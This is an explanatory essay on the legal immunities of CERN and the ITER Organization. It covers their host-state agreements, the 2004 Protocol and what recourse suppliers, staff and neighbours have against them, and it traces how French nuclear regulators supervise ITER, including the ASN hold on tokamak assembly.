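# The legal immunities of CERN and ITER, and what recourse people have against them

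## What are CERN and ITER in law, and what does immunity mean?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs a particle physics laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. The ITER Organization is building a fusion reactor, the International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor, in southern France. Both are international organisations. States created them by treaty and gave each its own legal personality, so each can sign contracts, own buildings and hire people in its own name. The same states agreed that their national courts would not hear most claims against the two bodies, a protection called immunity. Immunity matters to anyone who works for CERN or ITER, sells to them, lives near them or worries about their experiments, because most people would otherwise take a dispute to a national court.

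### The two organisations

Twelve European states signed CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) in Paris, and it took effect on 29 September 1954. CERN now has 25 members, according to its *Our Member States*; Slovenia joined most recently, in 2025. The Convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character", rules out military work and obliges CERN to make its results public. CERN builds accelerators, which drive particles to very high energies; the best known is the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The site lay wholly in Switzerland until CERN extended it into France in 1965, so CERN has two host states. A Council of member-state delegates, with one vote per state, sets policy, approves programmes and adopts the budget. Most decisions need only a simple majority, but the Council tries to get close to unanimity,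 according to CERN's *Our Governance*. The Council appoints a Director-General, by a two-thirds majority of all members, to manage the laboratory and represent CERN in law. Mark Thomson holds the post in 2026.

ITER is younger than CERN and has a more unusual membership. China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community, through which EU states cooperate on nuclear matters) signed the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006), or ITER Agreement. It entered into force in October 2007 for an initial 35 years. At Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, next to the Cadarache research centre, ITER is assembling a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields confine extremely hot gas. The aim is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, without supplying electricity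 to the grid. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reports that the last of the chamber's nine steel sectors reached the site in autumn 2026 and that the first fusion operation is planned for 2035. The EU pays almost half the construction cost, and the other six members split the rest equally.

ITER's Council has similar tasks to CERN's but votes differently. When members cannot reach consensus, their votes are normally weighted by their contributions, but a few decisions require unanimity, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget and any waiver of ITER's immunity. The Director-General is the organisation's chief executive and legal representative, and serves a five-year term that can be renewed once. Pietro Barabaschi has held the job since October 2022 and leads about 1,100 directly employed staff, by the ITER Organization's count.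 At both organisations, the Director-General and staff may not take instructions from any government.

France is not itself a member of ITER. Euratom signed the ITER Agreement instead, and the agreement calls Euratom the "Host Party" and France the "Host State". Grammatico-Vidal, head legal adviser at the French agency for the project, explains in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* that it was uncertain whether Euratom's signature alone could bind France on a matter like immunity, and that French courts disregard immunities that have not properly entered French law. France and ITER therefore signed their own headquarters agreement in November 2007, which took effect in April 2008. CERN did not have this problem, because both of its host states are members and each made its own agreement with the organisation.

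### One unpaid bill, several protections

Suppose a firm in Munich sells CERN cooling pumps for €200,000 and is never paid. (This example ignores the arbitration clause that a real CERN contract should contain.) A German judge would have to apply CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities* (2004), the treaty that covers CERN in member states other than its two hosts, because Germany has ratified it.

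If a pump supplier sues CERN in Munich for payment, CERN can plead **immunity from jurisdiction**, and the judge must then dismiss the case without considering whether the pumps worked or whether CERN owes anything. The immunity covers CERN's "official activities", which the Protocol defines to include administrative work, so buying pumps for an accelerator almost certainly qualifies.

Now suppose that CERN's Council gives up the immunity for this one case, which is called a **waiver**. The trial goes ahead and the firm wins, but CERN still does not pay. The firm asks the court to seize money in a CERN bank account in Frankfurt. The money is covered by **immunity from execution**, which protects CERN's property from seizure wherever it is. The Protocol has separate waiver clauses for lawsuits and seizure, so the Council did not agree to the seizure by agreeing to the trial. The firm therefore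 cannot enforce its judgment against the account.

**Inviolability** protects an organisation's premises and documents. If the firm wants its pumps back instead of the money, it cannot send a bailiff to Geneva to collect them, because the 1955 agreement between Switzerland and CERN, which LexFind reproduces in German, bars Swiss officials from entering CERN's premises without the express consent of the Director-General or an authorised representative. The firm's lawyers also could not compel the production of CERN's internal delivery records, because the Protocol protects CERN's documents wherever they are and whoever holds them. However, officials may presume consent in a fire or similar disaster if there is no time to ask for it, and CERN may not let anyone the police are looking for take refuge in its buildings.

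The ITER Organization's *Agreement on the privileges and immunities* gives ITER the same protections in slightly different words. Both texts contain a few standing exceptions, including one for road accidents, so someone hit by an ITER van can sue even if ITER has not waived its immunity.

The rest of the firm's case depends on a waiver, and the two organisations have different rules for granting one. CERN's Protocol sets no special majority, so the Convention's default of a simple majority appears to apply. At ITER all seven members have to agree, so any one of them can block a waiver. The ITER Agreement requires a waiver if immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the interests of ITER and its members, but the Council, which is ITER's own governing body, decides whether both conditions are met.

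### Why states grant immunity

The standard justification for immunity is the doctrine of functional necessity, under which an organisation gets the immunities it needs to work independently, and no more. Both founding treaties contain a version of it. ITER's members promised such immunities "as are necessary for the exercise of its functions". CERN's founders were more cautious, and in 1953 wrote of immunities, "if any, as they agree to be necessary", which left open the possibility of granting none.

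One reason a physics laboratory needs immunity is to stay independent of its host state. The organisation has no territory of its own, so it always sits on land where a host state makes the law. Eva-Maria Gröniger-Voss, who negotiated the 2004 Protocol as CERN's Legal Counsel, explained in CERN Bulletin's *New Protocol grants CERN privileges and immunities* that without protection, a state could choose which of CERN's people get work permits, or turn staff back at the border. It could also tax CERN's income, which consists of the other members' contributions.

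The other usual reason for immunity is equality among members, which the tax example also shows. If one government can tax or obstruct the common project, it has a power over that project that its partners lack. Grammatico-Vidal makes this point about France, which would have a dominant position over the members without ITER's immunities. This matters in practice at ITER because its members are not all on good terms. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes how Russia still takes part despite EU sanctions. Russia would be unlikely to leave equipment in Provence if a European court could freeze it.

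Both reasons are convincing when the threat comes from a government, but less obviously so when the other party is an unpaid supplier. Gröniger-Voss's examples are all acts of administrations (permits, borders, taxes), and for immunity from the courts she gives only the general reason that it keeps CERN independent of individual member states. One could add that courts are also organs of the host state, and that an injunction could stop an experiment as surely as a tax could. But that argument applies only to injunctions, and doesn't show that CERN could not work independently if it had to pay its suppliers.

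The "no more" in the doctrine also restrains immunity less than one might expect, because nearly everything a laboratory does, even ordering office chairs, serves its functions in some way. A court that asks only whether an act belonged to the organisation's official activities will therefore nearly always answer yes, which makes an immunity justified by function close to absolute in practice.

### How this differs from the immunity of states

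Foreign states used to have a similarly broad protection in each other's courts. Many courts have since cut it back, and now separate what a state does as a sovereign, such as expelling a diplomat, from what any private trader could do. In 1963 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that Iran had no immunity against a firm that wanted payment for repairing the heating at the Iranian embassy. The United States wrote an exception for commercial activity into its Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976, and Britain did much the same in its State Immunity Act of 1978. Had the Munich firm sold its pumps to a foreign energy ministry, it could probably have sued at home. (Seizing the ministry's bank account would still have been difficult, because courts protect state property more strongly than they protect states from trial.)

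International organisations have mostly kept the older, broader protection. Grammatico-Vidal takes the strongest position, that their immunities are absolute unless they expressly renounce them and that no domestic law can provide otherwise. Some national courts would not go that far, but the Swiss Federal Tribunal came close in *Groupement d'Entreprises Fougerolle v CERN*. A consortium of five companies that had carried out works for CERN asked the tribunal to annul an arbitration award that gave it far less than it had claimed. The tribunal declared the appeal inadmissible because CERN was immune, even though the works contract was clearly commercial.

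A state that is immune abroad still has courts at home, where an unpaid creditor can at least try to sue. CERN has no such courts. This is a reason to give CERN broader immunity than a state, because it would be more exposed if its host's judges turned against it. It is also a reason to give CERN narrower immunity, because a claimant is left worse off when those judges decline to act.

### The people who work there

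Staff have narrower immunity than diplomats. Under CERN's Protocol, an official is immune from suit for acts, "including words spoken or written", that fall within the official's duties. If a CERN engineer rejects a firm's pumps as defective in an insulting letter, the firm cannot sue her over the letter, even after she retires. Her landlord can still sue her for unpaid rent. If she knocks down a cyclist with her car, she has no immunity, even if she was driving to a meeting for CERN. ITER's staff have much the same immunity. People who work on the ITER site for a contractor have none, and ordinary French law applies to them.

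In addition to immunity for official acts, the Director-General has the status of a diplomatic agent of comparable rank under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961. This status protects against arrest, prosecution and most civil suits over private matters. The landlord who could sue the engineer would probably have to wait for the Director-General to leave office before suing, because the diplomatic immunity ends then and only the immunity for official acts remains. States need not grant diplomatic immunity to their own nationals or permanent residents.

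At CERN, the Director-General can lift an official's immunity, and the Council can lift the Director-General's. Under the Protocol, they must do so when immunity would impede the course of justice and lifting it would not defeat its purpose. Gröniger-Voss gave a narrower account in the CERN Bulletin, saying that CERN would consider a request to lift immunity, for example in a criminal case, "solely from the perspective of the Organization's interest". The Protocol also requires CERN to consider the course of justice.

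### Immune does not mean lawful

Immunity stops a judge from deciding a claim but does not cancel the claim. CERN still owes the Munich firm €200,000 after the judge has dismissed the case, and the firm may pursue the debt in any forum that CERN accepts. Under a single paragraph of the ITER Agreement, ITER must compensate people for damage where it is legally liable, but this obligation does not waive its immunity. Gröniger-Voss likewise denied that CERN operates in a "legal vacuum", arguing that the Protocol obliges it to settle disputes by other means.

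The CERN and ITER sites remain the territory of their host states. The Swiss Federal Council's *Agreements with France and CERN on the law applicable to companies* (2012) confirms that Swiss law applies on the Swiss part of CERN's site and French law on the French part. Grammatico-Vidal writes that ITER's privileges "do not create a special territory". She adds that French law applies on the ground at Cadarache, but binds the ITER Organization itself only where the founding treaty provides for this, as it does for nuclear safety, or where ITER has accepted French law in a contract. Otherwise, ITER follows its own rules and international law. An ITER employee passed over for promotion may therefore find that no French court can hear the complaint, and also that French employment law never governed the decision.

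## What do CERN's agreements with Switzerland, France and its other members protect?

Which treaty protects CERN depends on the country where someone sues it. A 1955 agreement covers Switzerland, and a 1965 agreement, rewritten in 1972, covers France. The 2004 Protocol, which determined the outcome of the Munich pump supplier's case, covers most of the other members. The texts overlap a good deal, but the Swiss agreement, the oldest, grants the broadest immunity.

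### The Swiss agreement of 1955

Article 3 of the Swiss Federal Council's *Accord entre le Conseil Fédéral Suisse et l’Organisation Européenne pour la Recherche* (1955) bars Swiss officials from entering without consent, and at first it applied to all of CERN's land. When Switzerland was about to provide more land for a much larger accelerator, the two sides agreed in CERN's *Échange de lettres des 13 juillet/21 août 1973* (1973) that the ban covers only buildings, enclosed land and underground installations, so a police officer can cross an unfenced CERN field without asking. Unlike the Protocol, Article 3 has no exception for fires, but CERN lists a separate agreement with both host states on mutual assistance in emergencies.

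Article 6 gives CERN immunity from every form of legal action, unless the Council or someone to whom it has delegated the power expressly waives it. A second paragraph protects CERN's property from search, confiscation and any other kind of seizure, and does not mention waiver at all. Article 2 ties CERN's immunities in general to what its functions require, but Article 6 itself is not limited to official activities and has no exception for road accidents. If a CERN van hits a cyclist in Geneva, she therefore cannot use the exception that would let her sue in Munich. (Swiss traffic law does allow injured people to claim directly from a vehicle's insurer, which probably helps her more than a lawsuit against CERN would.)

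Article 22 gives the Director-General, who judges whether the conditions are met, much the same duty to lift an official's immunity as the Protocol does. The Council may lift the Director-General's own immunity but, unlike under the Protocol, has no stated duty to do so. Article 22 covers only people, so nothing in the agreement obliges the Council to lift CERN's own immunity.

Article 24 requires CERN to make "appropriate" arrangements for the satisfactory settlement of disputes over contracts and other questions of private law. CERN must do the same for disputes involving an official whose immunity it has not lifted.

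Articles 25 and 26 protect Switzerland, which bears no international responsibility for what CERN and its staff do in their work. A foreign government whose citizens CERN had harmed could therefore not hold Switzerland liable merely for being the host. Switzerland also keeps the right to take any precautions its security requires.

### A bargain that only two parties can enforce

Articles 6 and 24 make most sense as a bargain. Switzerland does not let people sue CERN in its courts, and CERN promises to give them some other way to settle their claims. But the agreement does not make CERN's immunity conditional on keeping that promise.

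Suppose the unpaid pump supplier is in Geneva, its contract has no arbitration clause and CERN ignores its letters. CERN is then probably in breach of Article 24, but Article 6 still protects it from a lawsuit, whether the supplier sues for the price of the pumps or for the breach of Article 24. Swiss courts do apply treaties directly when the wording is clear enough, but they cannot hear either claim unless human rights law gives them a reason to set the immunity aside.

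Article 28 provides for a three-member tribunal to decide disputes about the agreement, but only the Swiss government and CERN can bring a case. The supplier can ask the government to bring one on its behalf, but the government can refuse. Switzerland's only other means of pressure under the agreement is to ask for a revision and, if the talks fail, end the agreement with two years' notice, which would be far out of proportion to an unpaid invoice.

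The bargain therefore depends mostly on CERN's willingness to keep its side. CERN generally uses arbitration for disputes with contractors, as it did with the Fougerolle consortium. A person with no contract has less protection, because Article 24 does not specify what CERN must offer them.

### An early test of personal immunity

Article 15 of the Swiss agreement gives the Director-General and certain senior officials the same privileges as senior staff of other international organisations in Switzerland. The Cantonal Supervisory Authority of Geneva's *CERN Senior Official Immunity Case* (1964) concerned the scope of this protection. A senior official's separated wife owed her lawyer fees from the couple's matrimonial proceedings. In 1963 the lawyer had the Geneva debt office send her a summons to pay, and she paid part of the sum. He asked the office to enforce the rest in November 1964,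 but after a claim of diplomatic immunity it cancelled the summons and stopped the case.

The lawyer challenged this and won in part. The authority accepted that the official's immunity extended to his wife even though they were separated, but held that an existing waiver for the matrimonial proceedings also covered debt proceedings resulting from them. The summons was therefore valid, but enforcement had to wait until CERN decided on a request for waiver.

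This immunity does not seem to have helped CERN do physics. Under Article 22, immunities are not meant for officials' personal advantage, yet here immunity delayed the payment of a private legal bill. The Swiss authority decided how far the existing waiver reached and left CERN to decide whether to grant another. A single decision by a cantonal body doesn't establish much about Swiss law today, but this division of authority illustrates a pattern in CERN's agreements.

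### The French agreement

The first French agreement, of 1965, covered only the land that CERN leased from France, about 40 hectares next to the Swiss site. By 1971 France had promised another 411 hectares for the new accelerator. Taittinger (1972), in *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Affaires étrangères*, told the French Senate that CERN had asked for a legal status valid throughout France, and that revising the agreement was also meant to avoid awkward differences from the Swiss rules. The revised agreement took effect in March 1973.

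The French agreement resembles the Swiss one in most of the respects that Taittinger described. CERN has immunity from jurisdiction, and its buildings, enclosed land and underground installations are inviolable. Article XV sets out when immunity may be lifted. In Article XXI, France disclaims international responsibility for CERN's acts, and in Article XXII it keeps its right to protect its own security. Taittinger covered only what he considered the essential provisions, so his summary doesn't establish whether the French text has a counterpart to Article 24 of the Swiss agreement.

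France would probably not fight CERN hard over a private supplier's €200,000, since it was accommodating in a property tax dispute over €1.2 million of its own money. A French tax office had exempted CERN's pension fund from transfer duties in 1983 and later withdrew the exemption, but CERN did not accept that France could do so unilaterally. In 2008 CERN bought two buildings in Paris and left €1.2 million in duties unpaid. Under a settlement signed in 2013, CERN agreed to pay, France promised a contribution to offset the payment, and future purchases of official premises became exempt (Pintat 2015, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*). According to Pintat, France wanted to avoid damage to its reputation as a host of international organisations.

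The border runs through CERN's site, so France and Switzerland also needed an agreement with each other. The Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965) normally confines each country's police to its own side. In an emergency, they may cross the border within the site to arrest a suspect, but they must hand the suspect over to the other country's officers. Each country tries its own nationals for offences on the other's part of the site, so a French technician who steals copper cable in the Swiss part goes before a French court. The police must still respect CERN's rights under its own agreements, including the inviolability of its buildings.

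### The 2004 Protocol for the other members

CERN's founders expected it to conclude immunity agreements with all its members, but for fifty years only the host states formally granted it privileges and immunities. Gröniger-Voss told the CERN Bulletin that this arrangement worked until CERN built the LHC. More than twenty firms in about ten countries made the major components of the LHC's 1,232 dipole magnets, and moving these parts across borders led to tax costs that the exemptions in Switzerland and France did not cover. The Council set up a working group in 2001, and the Protocol came into force in February 2007, after the United Kingdom became the twelfth state to ratify it.

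The main problem was thus one of taxes and customs, but the drafters also set out CERN's immunity more carefully than their predecessors had in 1955. Under Article 5 of CERN's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* (2004), a national court can hear a case about CERN's official activities in four situations:

- The Council has waived immunity in that case.
- An outsider claims damages for an accident with a CERN vehicle, or the case concerns a traffic offence with one.
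- Someone wants to enforce an arbitration award made under the Protocol.
- CERN has itself sued, and the other side brings a directly related counter-claim. If CERN sued the Munich firm over faulty pumps, for instance, the firm could demand its unpaid €200,000 in the same proceedings.

The exception for arbitration awards may be worth less than it appears, because Article 5's separate paragraph on seizure does not include it. Apart from a waiver, that paragraph allows only temporary measures to prevent or investigate motor accidents and the attachment of an official's salary for the official's own debts. A German court could apparently declare the Munich firm's award enforceable and still be unable to seize money in CERN's account in Frankfurt. This narrower reading seems more likely to be right because the drafters wrote two lists of exceptions and put awards in only one, although the firm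 could object that it makes the exception almost useless.

In return, Article 16 requires CERN to include an arbitration clause in every written contract except those with its staff, and to send disputes over staff contracts to the ILO Administrative Tribunal (ILOAT) or a similar international tribunal. CERN must also provide "appropriate modes of settlement" for claims that do not arise from a contract, such as claims for damage.

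| | Swiss agreement (1955) | Protocol (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| What immunity from jurisdiction covers | Every form of legal action | CERN's official activities |
| Who can waive it | The Council or its delegate | The Council |
| Other exceptions | None | Road accidents and traffic offences, arbitration awards, related counter-claims |
| Contract disputes | "Appropriate" arrangements | Arbitration clause in written contracts |
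| Required quality of settlement | "Satisfactory" | Due process, with a view to a timely, fair, impartial and binding result |
| Who can take CERN to a tribunal over a breach | Switzerland | Any state party |
| How a state can leave | Two years' notice, after failed talks on revision | One year's notice |

Contractors gain most from the change, because an arbitration clause gives a firm a right it can use without a government's help. An outsider injured by CERN has no such clause. CERN has to offer some fair procedure, but if it offers none, only a state that is party to the Protocol can take CERN to the international tribunal provided for in Articles 18 and 19. The tribunal's award is final.

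The Protocol does not apply in Switzerland or France, where CERN's neighbours live. Gröniger-Voss explained in 2007 that the two countries had stayed outside it because their own agreements with CERN remained valid. They still had not joined in June 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol on the privileges and immunities of the European Organization* listed 22 parties. Joining might not change much for people in Geneva, because under Article 22 of the Protocol a host state's own agreement prevails wherever the two conflict. The cyclist would probably still face the blanket immunity of 1955. A Geneva supplier benefits indirectly, because CERN promised the other states that it would put an arbitration clause in all its written contracts, including those with firms outside their territory.

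Two newer members, Estonia and Slovenia, are not on the list either. If a supplier sued CERN in Tallinn, CERN would need another basis for its immunity, such as customary international law or Estonian legislation. Latvia has joined the Protocol without being a full member of CERN, and Cyprus is in the process of joining too. The Republic of Cyprus' *Ο περί του Πρωτοκόλλου για τα Προνόμια και τις Ασυλίες* (2026), a law of 17 July 2026, approves the Protocol, which binds Cyprus thirty days after it deposits its instrument of accession with UNESCO.

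### CERN in the United States

Gröniger-Voss also hoped that the United States, Russia and India, which had helped to build the LHC, would join the Protocol, but none of them has. The United States grants immunity separately, under the US Code's *Privileges and Immunities of International Organizations*. An organisation qualifies if the United States takes part in it under a treaty or an Act of Congress and the President has designated it by executive order. President George W. Bush designated ITER in November 2007, by an order published in the Federal Register as *Designating the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization as a Public International Organization* (2007).

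CERN would need a special law to be covered by the US immunity statute, because the United States is not a member. The US Congress' *S. 1579* (2025) would allow the President to extend the statute to CERN, on conditions that the President may set. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the bill in June 2025, and the House of Representatives passed a similar one, the US Congress' *PARTNER Act*. The Senate bill was still waiting for a vote in June 2026, according to *PARTNER with ASEAN, CERN, and PIF Act* on the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Until Congress passes such a law and the President issues an order under it, CERN cannot rely on the immunity statute if it is sued in an American court. It could still raise other defences, such as that the court has no jurisdiction over a laboratory in Europe.

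### Who supervises radiation safety?

Particle beams make parts of CERN's accelerators radioactive, but inviolability alone would allow CERN to refuse entry to government inspectors. CERN's host agreements require it to avoid endangering the security of Switzerland and France, and on this basis it made separate arrangements with each country. Different rules then applied to the French and Swiss parts of what was technically a single installation, as CERN (2010) told its Council when proposing a common agreement. Switzerland, France and CERN signed the common agreement, the *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (Swiss Federal Council, 2010), on 15 November 2010, and it took effect in September 2011.

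The French nuclear safety authority (ASN, since 2025 part of a larger body called ASNR) and the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health negotiated the agreement. They meet CERN at least twice a year. They can inspect its site, together or separately, but CERN has to agree to the dates and the annual programme. They can make extra visits if circumstances require. After each visit, the regulators write a follow-up letter with any observations or requests. CERN must respond, but the agreement does not require it to comply or allow the regulators to issue orders or fines. French regulators have more power over ITER because its members agreed by treaty that it would follow French nuclear safety law.

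The regulators have more influence through the approvals that CERN needs from them. CERN writes its own radiation safety rules, but has to submit them to the regulators, who certify in writing that the rules protect people as well as national regulations would. The regulators must take CERN's operating needs into account when they do this. They also approve CERN's methods for estimating the effects of radiation on staff and neighbours, and accredit the service that measures workers' doses. CERN needs their permits to import or export radioactive material, and can only dispose of radioactive waste through routes that both countries have approved. A regulator could therefore make CERN's work difficult by withholding approval, without giving it an order. CERN must also report any significant event to the regulators immediately.

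In a serious case, Article 10 preserves each government's right to take measures for its own security, "which may include requesting CERN to suspend the operation of its Facilities". The words "may include" leave room for measures stronger than a request. Article 26 of the 1955 Swiss agreement similarly provides that nothing in the agreement affects Switzerland's right to take security precautions, so even the inviolability of CERN's premises does not limit that right. Switzerland must contact CERN as quickly as circumstances allow to agree on how to protect CERN's interests, but does not have to wait for CERN's consent. Neither text lists the measures that a government could take if CERN refused to switch off an accelerator.

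Ordinary disagreements follow a slower procedure. Suppose the regulators want thicker shielding around a beam line and CERN considers it unnecessary. The parties first try to settle the matter themselves. If they fail, the dispute goes to the President of CERN's Council, who can mediate or put it before the Council. After that, a single arbitrator decides under the rules of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague. The agreement does not specify whether the beam may keep running in the meantime, and it gives CERN's employees and neighbours no right to start the procedure or take part in it.

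## How can ITER be immune and still answer to French nuclear law?

France can order ITER to suspend its reactor, although French courts cannot normally hear a case against ITER. This is because ITER's treaties give it immunity from most lawsuits but also require it to obey French law on nuclear safety and several related subjects, and let French officials check that it does. CERN's regulators, by contrast, cannot give it orders.

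### Three treaties

Article 12 of the 2006 ITER Agreement, which all seven members signed, provides for immunities only in general terms. Article 14, as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires ITER to follow French law on nuclear safety, radiation, licensing, the health and safety of workers and the public, nuclear materials, the environment, and protection against sabotage and other malicious acts. Under Article 12, ITER's immunities do not reduce its duty to comply with these laws.

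A second treaty of 2006, the agreement on privileges and immunities, sets out the details. Under Article 4 of the text on the ITER Organization's website, ITER has immunity from jurisdiction and execution with four exceptions:

- ITER has expressly waived its immunity in a particular case.
- An outsider claims damages for an accident with an ITER vehicle, or the case concerns a traffic offence with one.
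- Someone wants to enforce an arbitration award.
- A creditor of an ITER employee has a final judgment and wants part of the employee's salary.

A supplier that has won an arbitration award is better off against ITER than against CERN, because ITER's separate paragraph on the seizure of property also makes an exception for awards. But an award against ITER may be harder to get, because CERN's Protocol requires an arbitration clause in written contracts with suppliers, whereas Article 23 of the ITER text provides only that ITER "may" agree to one. ITER's list of exceptions also lacks CERN's exception for counter-claims.

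Article 22 requires ITER to cooperate with national authorities so that they can enforce rules on health, licensing, the environment and labour inspection, and to prevent abuse of its immunities. It leaves the procedure to later agreements with the host state.

The United States is the only member that did not sign this second treaty. Article 12 of the ITER Agreement still requires the United States to grant ITER the immunities it needs. It does so through its own immunity statute, which President Bush extended to ITER by an order of November 2007. The statute gives international organisations the same immunity from suit as foreign governments. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that this means the immunity governments have today, which does not cover commercial activity. An unpaid pump supplier in Ohio, unlike one in Munich, might therefore be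 able to sue ITER at home if the deal had a close enough connection with the United States.

The third treaty is the headquarters agreement of 2007 between ITER and France, which France needed because it is not a member of ITER. In the Sénat's *Projet de loi autorisant l'approbation de l'accord* (2008), the government explained that Parliament had to approve the agreement because it concerned matters that only Parliament can regulate. According to Grammatico-Vidal, the agreement also settled how France would inspect the site.

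France has a long-term interest in the state of that site. When the experiments end, ITER will hand France the radioactive installation and a fund to pay for dismantling it.

### How France can enforce its safety rules

ITER first needed a licence. French law classes the reactor as a "basic nuclear installation", and Grammatico-Vidal notes that it is the first in France operated by an international organisation. The French government authorised ITER to create it by a decree of 9 November 2012. A year later the nuclear safety authority, ASN, issued a decision addressed to ITER as the operator, which set binding technical requirements for the reactor's design and construction (ASN 2013). Some of these requirements set "hold points", stages of construction that ITER may not begin without ASN's approval.

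Inspectors also need a way into ITER's buildings, which are inviolable. Under Article 3 of the headquarters agreement, published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), French authorities draw up inspection programmes in agreement with ITER's Director-General. Each programme sets a minimum and maximum number of visits, including unannounced ones. For nuclear safety, the initial range was five to ten visits a year, and France could propose a different range after the first twelve months.

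Once the Director-General has agreed to a programme of inspections, the agreement treats him as having consented to each one, so he cannot turn away an inspector who arrives unannounced. If inspectors find something wrong, they can make more visits than the agreed maximum. The presumption of consent then lasts until both sides agree that ITER has made all the required corrections. French officials who come for any other reason still need permission, except in a fire or similar emergency.

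An annex to the headquarters agreement also requires ITER to notify France without delay of any incident that could affect the installation's safety, or that could harm people, property or the environment through significant exposure to radiation. French officials may take their own samples to check ITER's measurements. ITER publishes a yearly safety report under French transparency law and asks a local information commission for its opinion on it. The latest report is the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER* (2026).

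Suppose inspectors find a faulty filter in the building where ITER will handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, but ITER considers the filter safe. The two sides must first try to resolve the matter in meetings. If they fail, Article 12 of the annex allows France to notify ITER of the corrections it considers necessary and set a deadline. After the deadline, France may take protective measures itself or impose them on ITER, and in an emergency it may order ITER to suspend operations. If the danger is serious and imminent, France can do all this immediately.

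Functional necessity is partly meant to prevent a host from dominating a common project, and a power to shut down the reactor could let it do so. The treaties therefore protect the other members in several ways. Either side can take a dispute about the headquarters agreement to arbitration, and ITER can challenge the regulator's decisions before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. If France tightens its rules on dismantling or nuclear waste, it must generally pay the extra cost of dismantling ITER. However, the members cannot simply vote to ignore French safety law, because Council decisions on Article 14 matters need Euratom's agreement.

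It is less clear what would happen if ITER refused an order. Article 4 of the headquarters agreement gives ITER immunity from "administrative" constraint, and safety is not among the exceptions. But under the same agreement, immunity does not affect ITER's safety duties, and Article 12 of the annex would be almost pointless if ITER could plead immunity against it. France could therefore probably cut off the power to a dangerous machine. It is more doubtful that France could fine or prosecute ITER afterwards, because punishment is not a protective measure. A prosecution would apparently need a waiver of immunity, and so the consent of all seven members.

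### Labour inspectors

French rules on safety at work apply to ITER too, but the headquarters agreement left visits by labour inspectors to a separate protocol. ITER's Director-General and the French research minister signed the protocol in January 2009 by an exchange of letters. The French Parliament approved it in April 2010, and France published it that July, according to the ITER Organization. By then, the headquarters agreement had been in effect for more than two years. Construction began that same year.

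Grammatico-Vidal expected people of more than thirty nationalities to work on the site, for ITER and for many contractors. Under Article 14, the same safety rules, mostly from the French Labour Code, apply to all of them. If an ITER engineer and a contractor's welder work beneath the same unsafe crane, the inspector can deal with the danger to both. Article 14 does not cover pay, promotion or dismissal, so ITER employees have to take complaints about these through ITER's own procedures.

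### The hold on reactor assembly

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked ASN for permission to start assembling the tokamak inside the cryostat, the vacuum container that surrounds the machine. This was the third hold point since construction began, and ASN had a year to examine the request. ASN refused on 25 January 2022 in a letter from its president, Bernard Doroszczuk, titled *Demande d'engagement de l'assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l'intérieur du cryostat* (2022).

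Many of ASN's reasons concerned radiation. ITER expected the machine to produce more neutrons over its lifetime than its design had to allow for. Neutrons make the materials around the reactor radioactive, and ASN found that ITER had not properly accounted for this in its radiation maps. ITER therefore could not show that people working in neighbouring rooms would be safe. It had also not finished designing the shielding.

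Shielding is heavy, and the reactor complex rests on a single concrete slab. ASN had let ITER pour the part of the slab under the tokamak in 2014, but before ITER installed the equipment, ASN wanted proof that it would not overload the slab. By 2022 ITER was still changing the design, so nobody could check the final weights. ITER's model of the building also left out the most severe earthquake that ASN wanted it to consider and known defects, such as places where the slab had lifted off its earthquake bearings.

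The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the hot gas, also had a problem. The first two of its nine sectors had the wrong dimensions, and ASN was not convinced that ITER's methods for welding them and checking the welds would work. It urged ITER not to do anything to these sectors that would be hard to reverse. It also recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, before ITER submitted a complete new application.

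Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, presented the refusal as a normal part of licensing in *Tokamak assembly hold point*. He wrote that ASN had asked for "some further clarifications" and that ITER aimed to provide key answers in the second quarter of 2022. But ASN's successor, ASNR, wrote in its report on 2025 that the hold was still in force and that ITER planned to apply again in 2026.

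ASN and ITER also described the hold differently. ASN had written that assembly of the tokamak could not begin. Perrier took this to mean only that ITER could not weld the first two sectors together, and ITER lowered one into the assembly pit in May 2022. ASNR seems to accept this narrower reading, because it later reported that three sectors were in the pit while repeating that assembling the vessel needed its authorisation.

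### Did the regulator delay ITER?

Perrier wrote in February 2022 that the refusal had not affected the assembly schedule "to date". This is plausible, because the second sector was still months from being ready. Later that year, ITER announced a further delay because of the misshapen sectors and corrosion in the thermal shields, which insulate the cold magnets. In its report on 2022, ASN criticised "a lack of safety culture" in how ITER had handled some of the manufacturing faults.

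ITER had to take the first sector back out of the pit. It lowered a sector in again in April 2025, according to the ITER Organization's *36th ITER Council*. The organization's *Tokamak assembly* (2026) dates the end of the shield repairs to July 2026. ITER had also come to consider welding the sectors in place too difficult, according to a presentation by Becoulet, of the ITER Organization. All this would have delayed ITER even without a regulator, so the hold itself probably added little delay in those years. It may even have saved time, since a loose sector is much easier to lift out than one welded to its neighbour, but ITER might have noticed the problem before welding anyway.

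The regulator could soon become the main cause of delay for the first time if ITER does not have permission to weld by the time all nine sectors are installed. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that ITER had installed the sixth sector almost six months ahead of schedule. Seven were in place by late November, and ITER plans to install the other two by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026).

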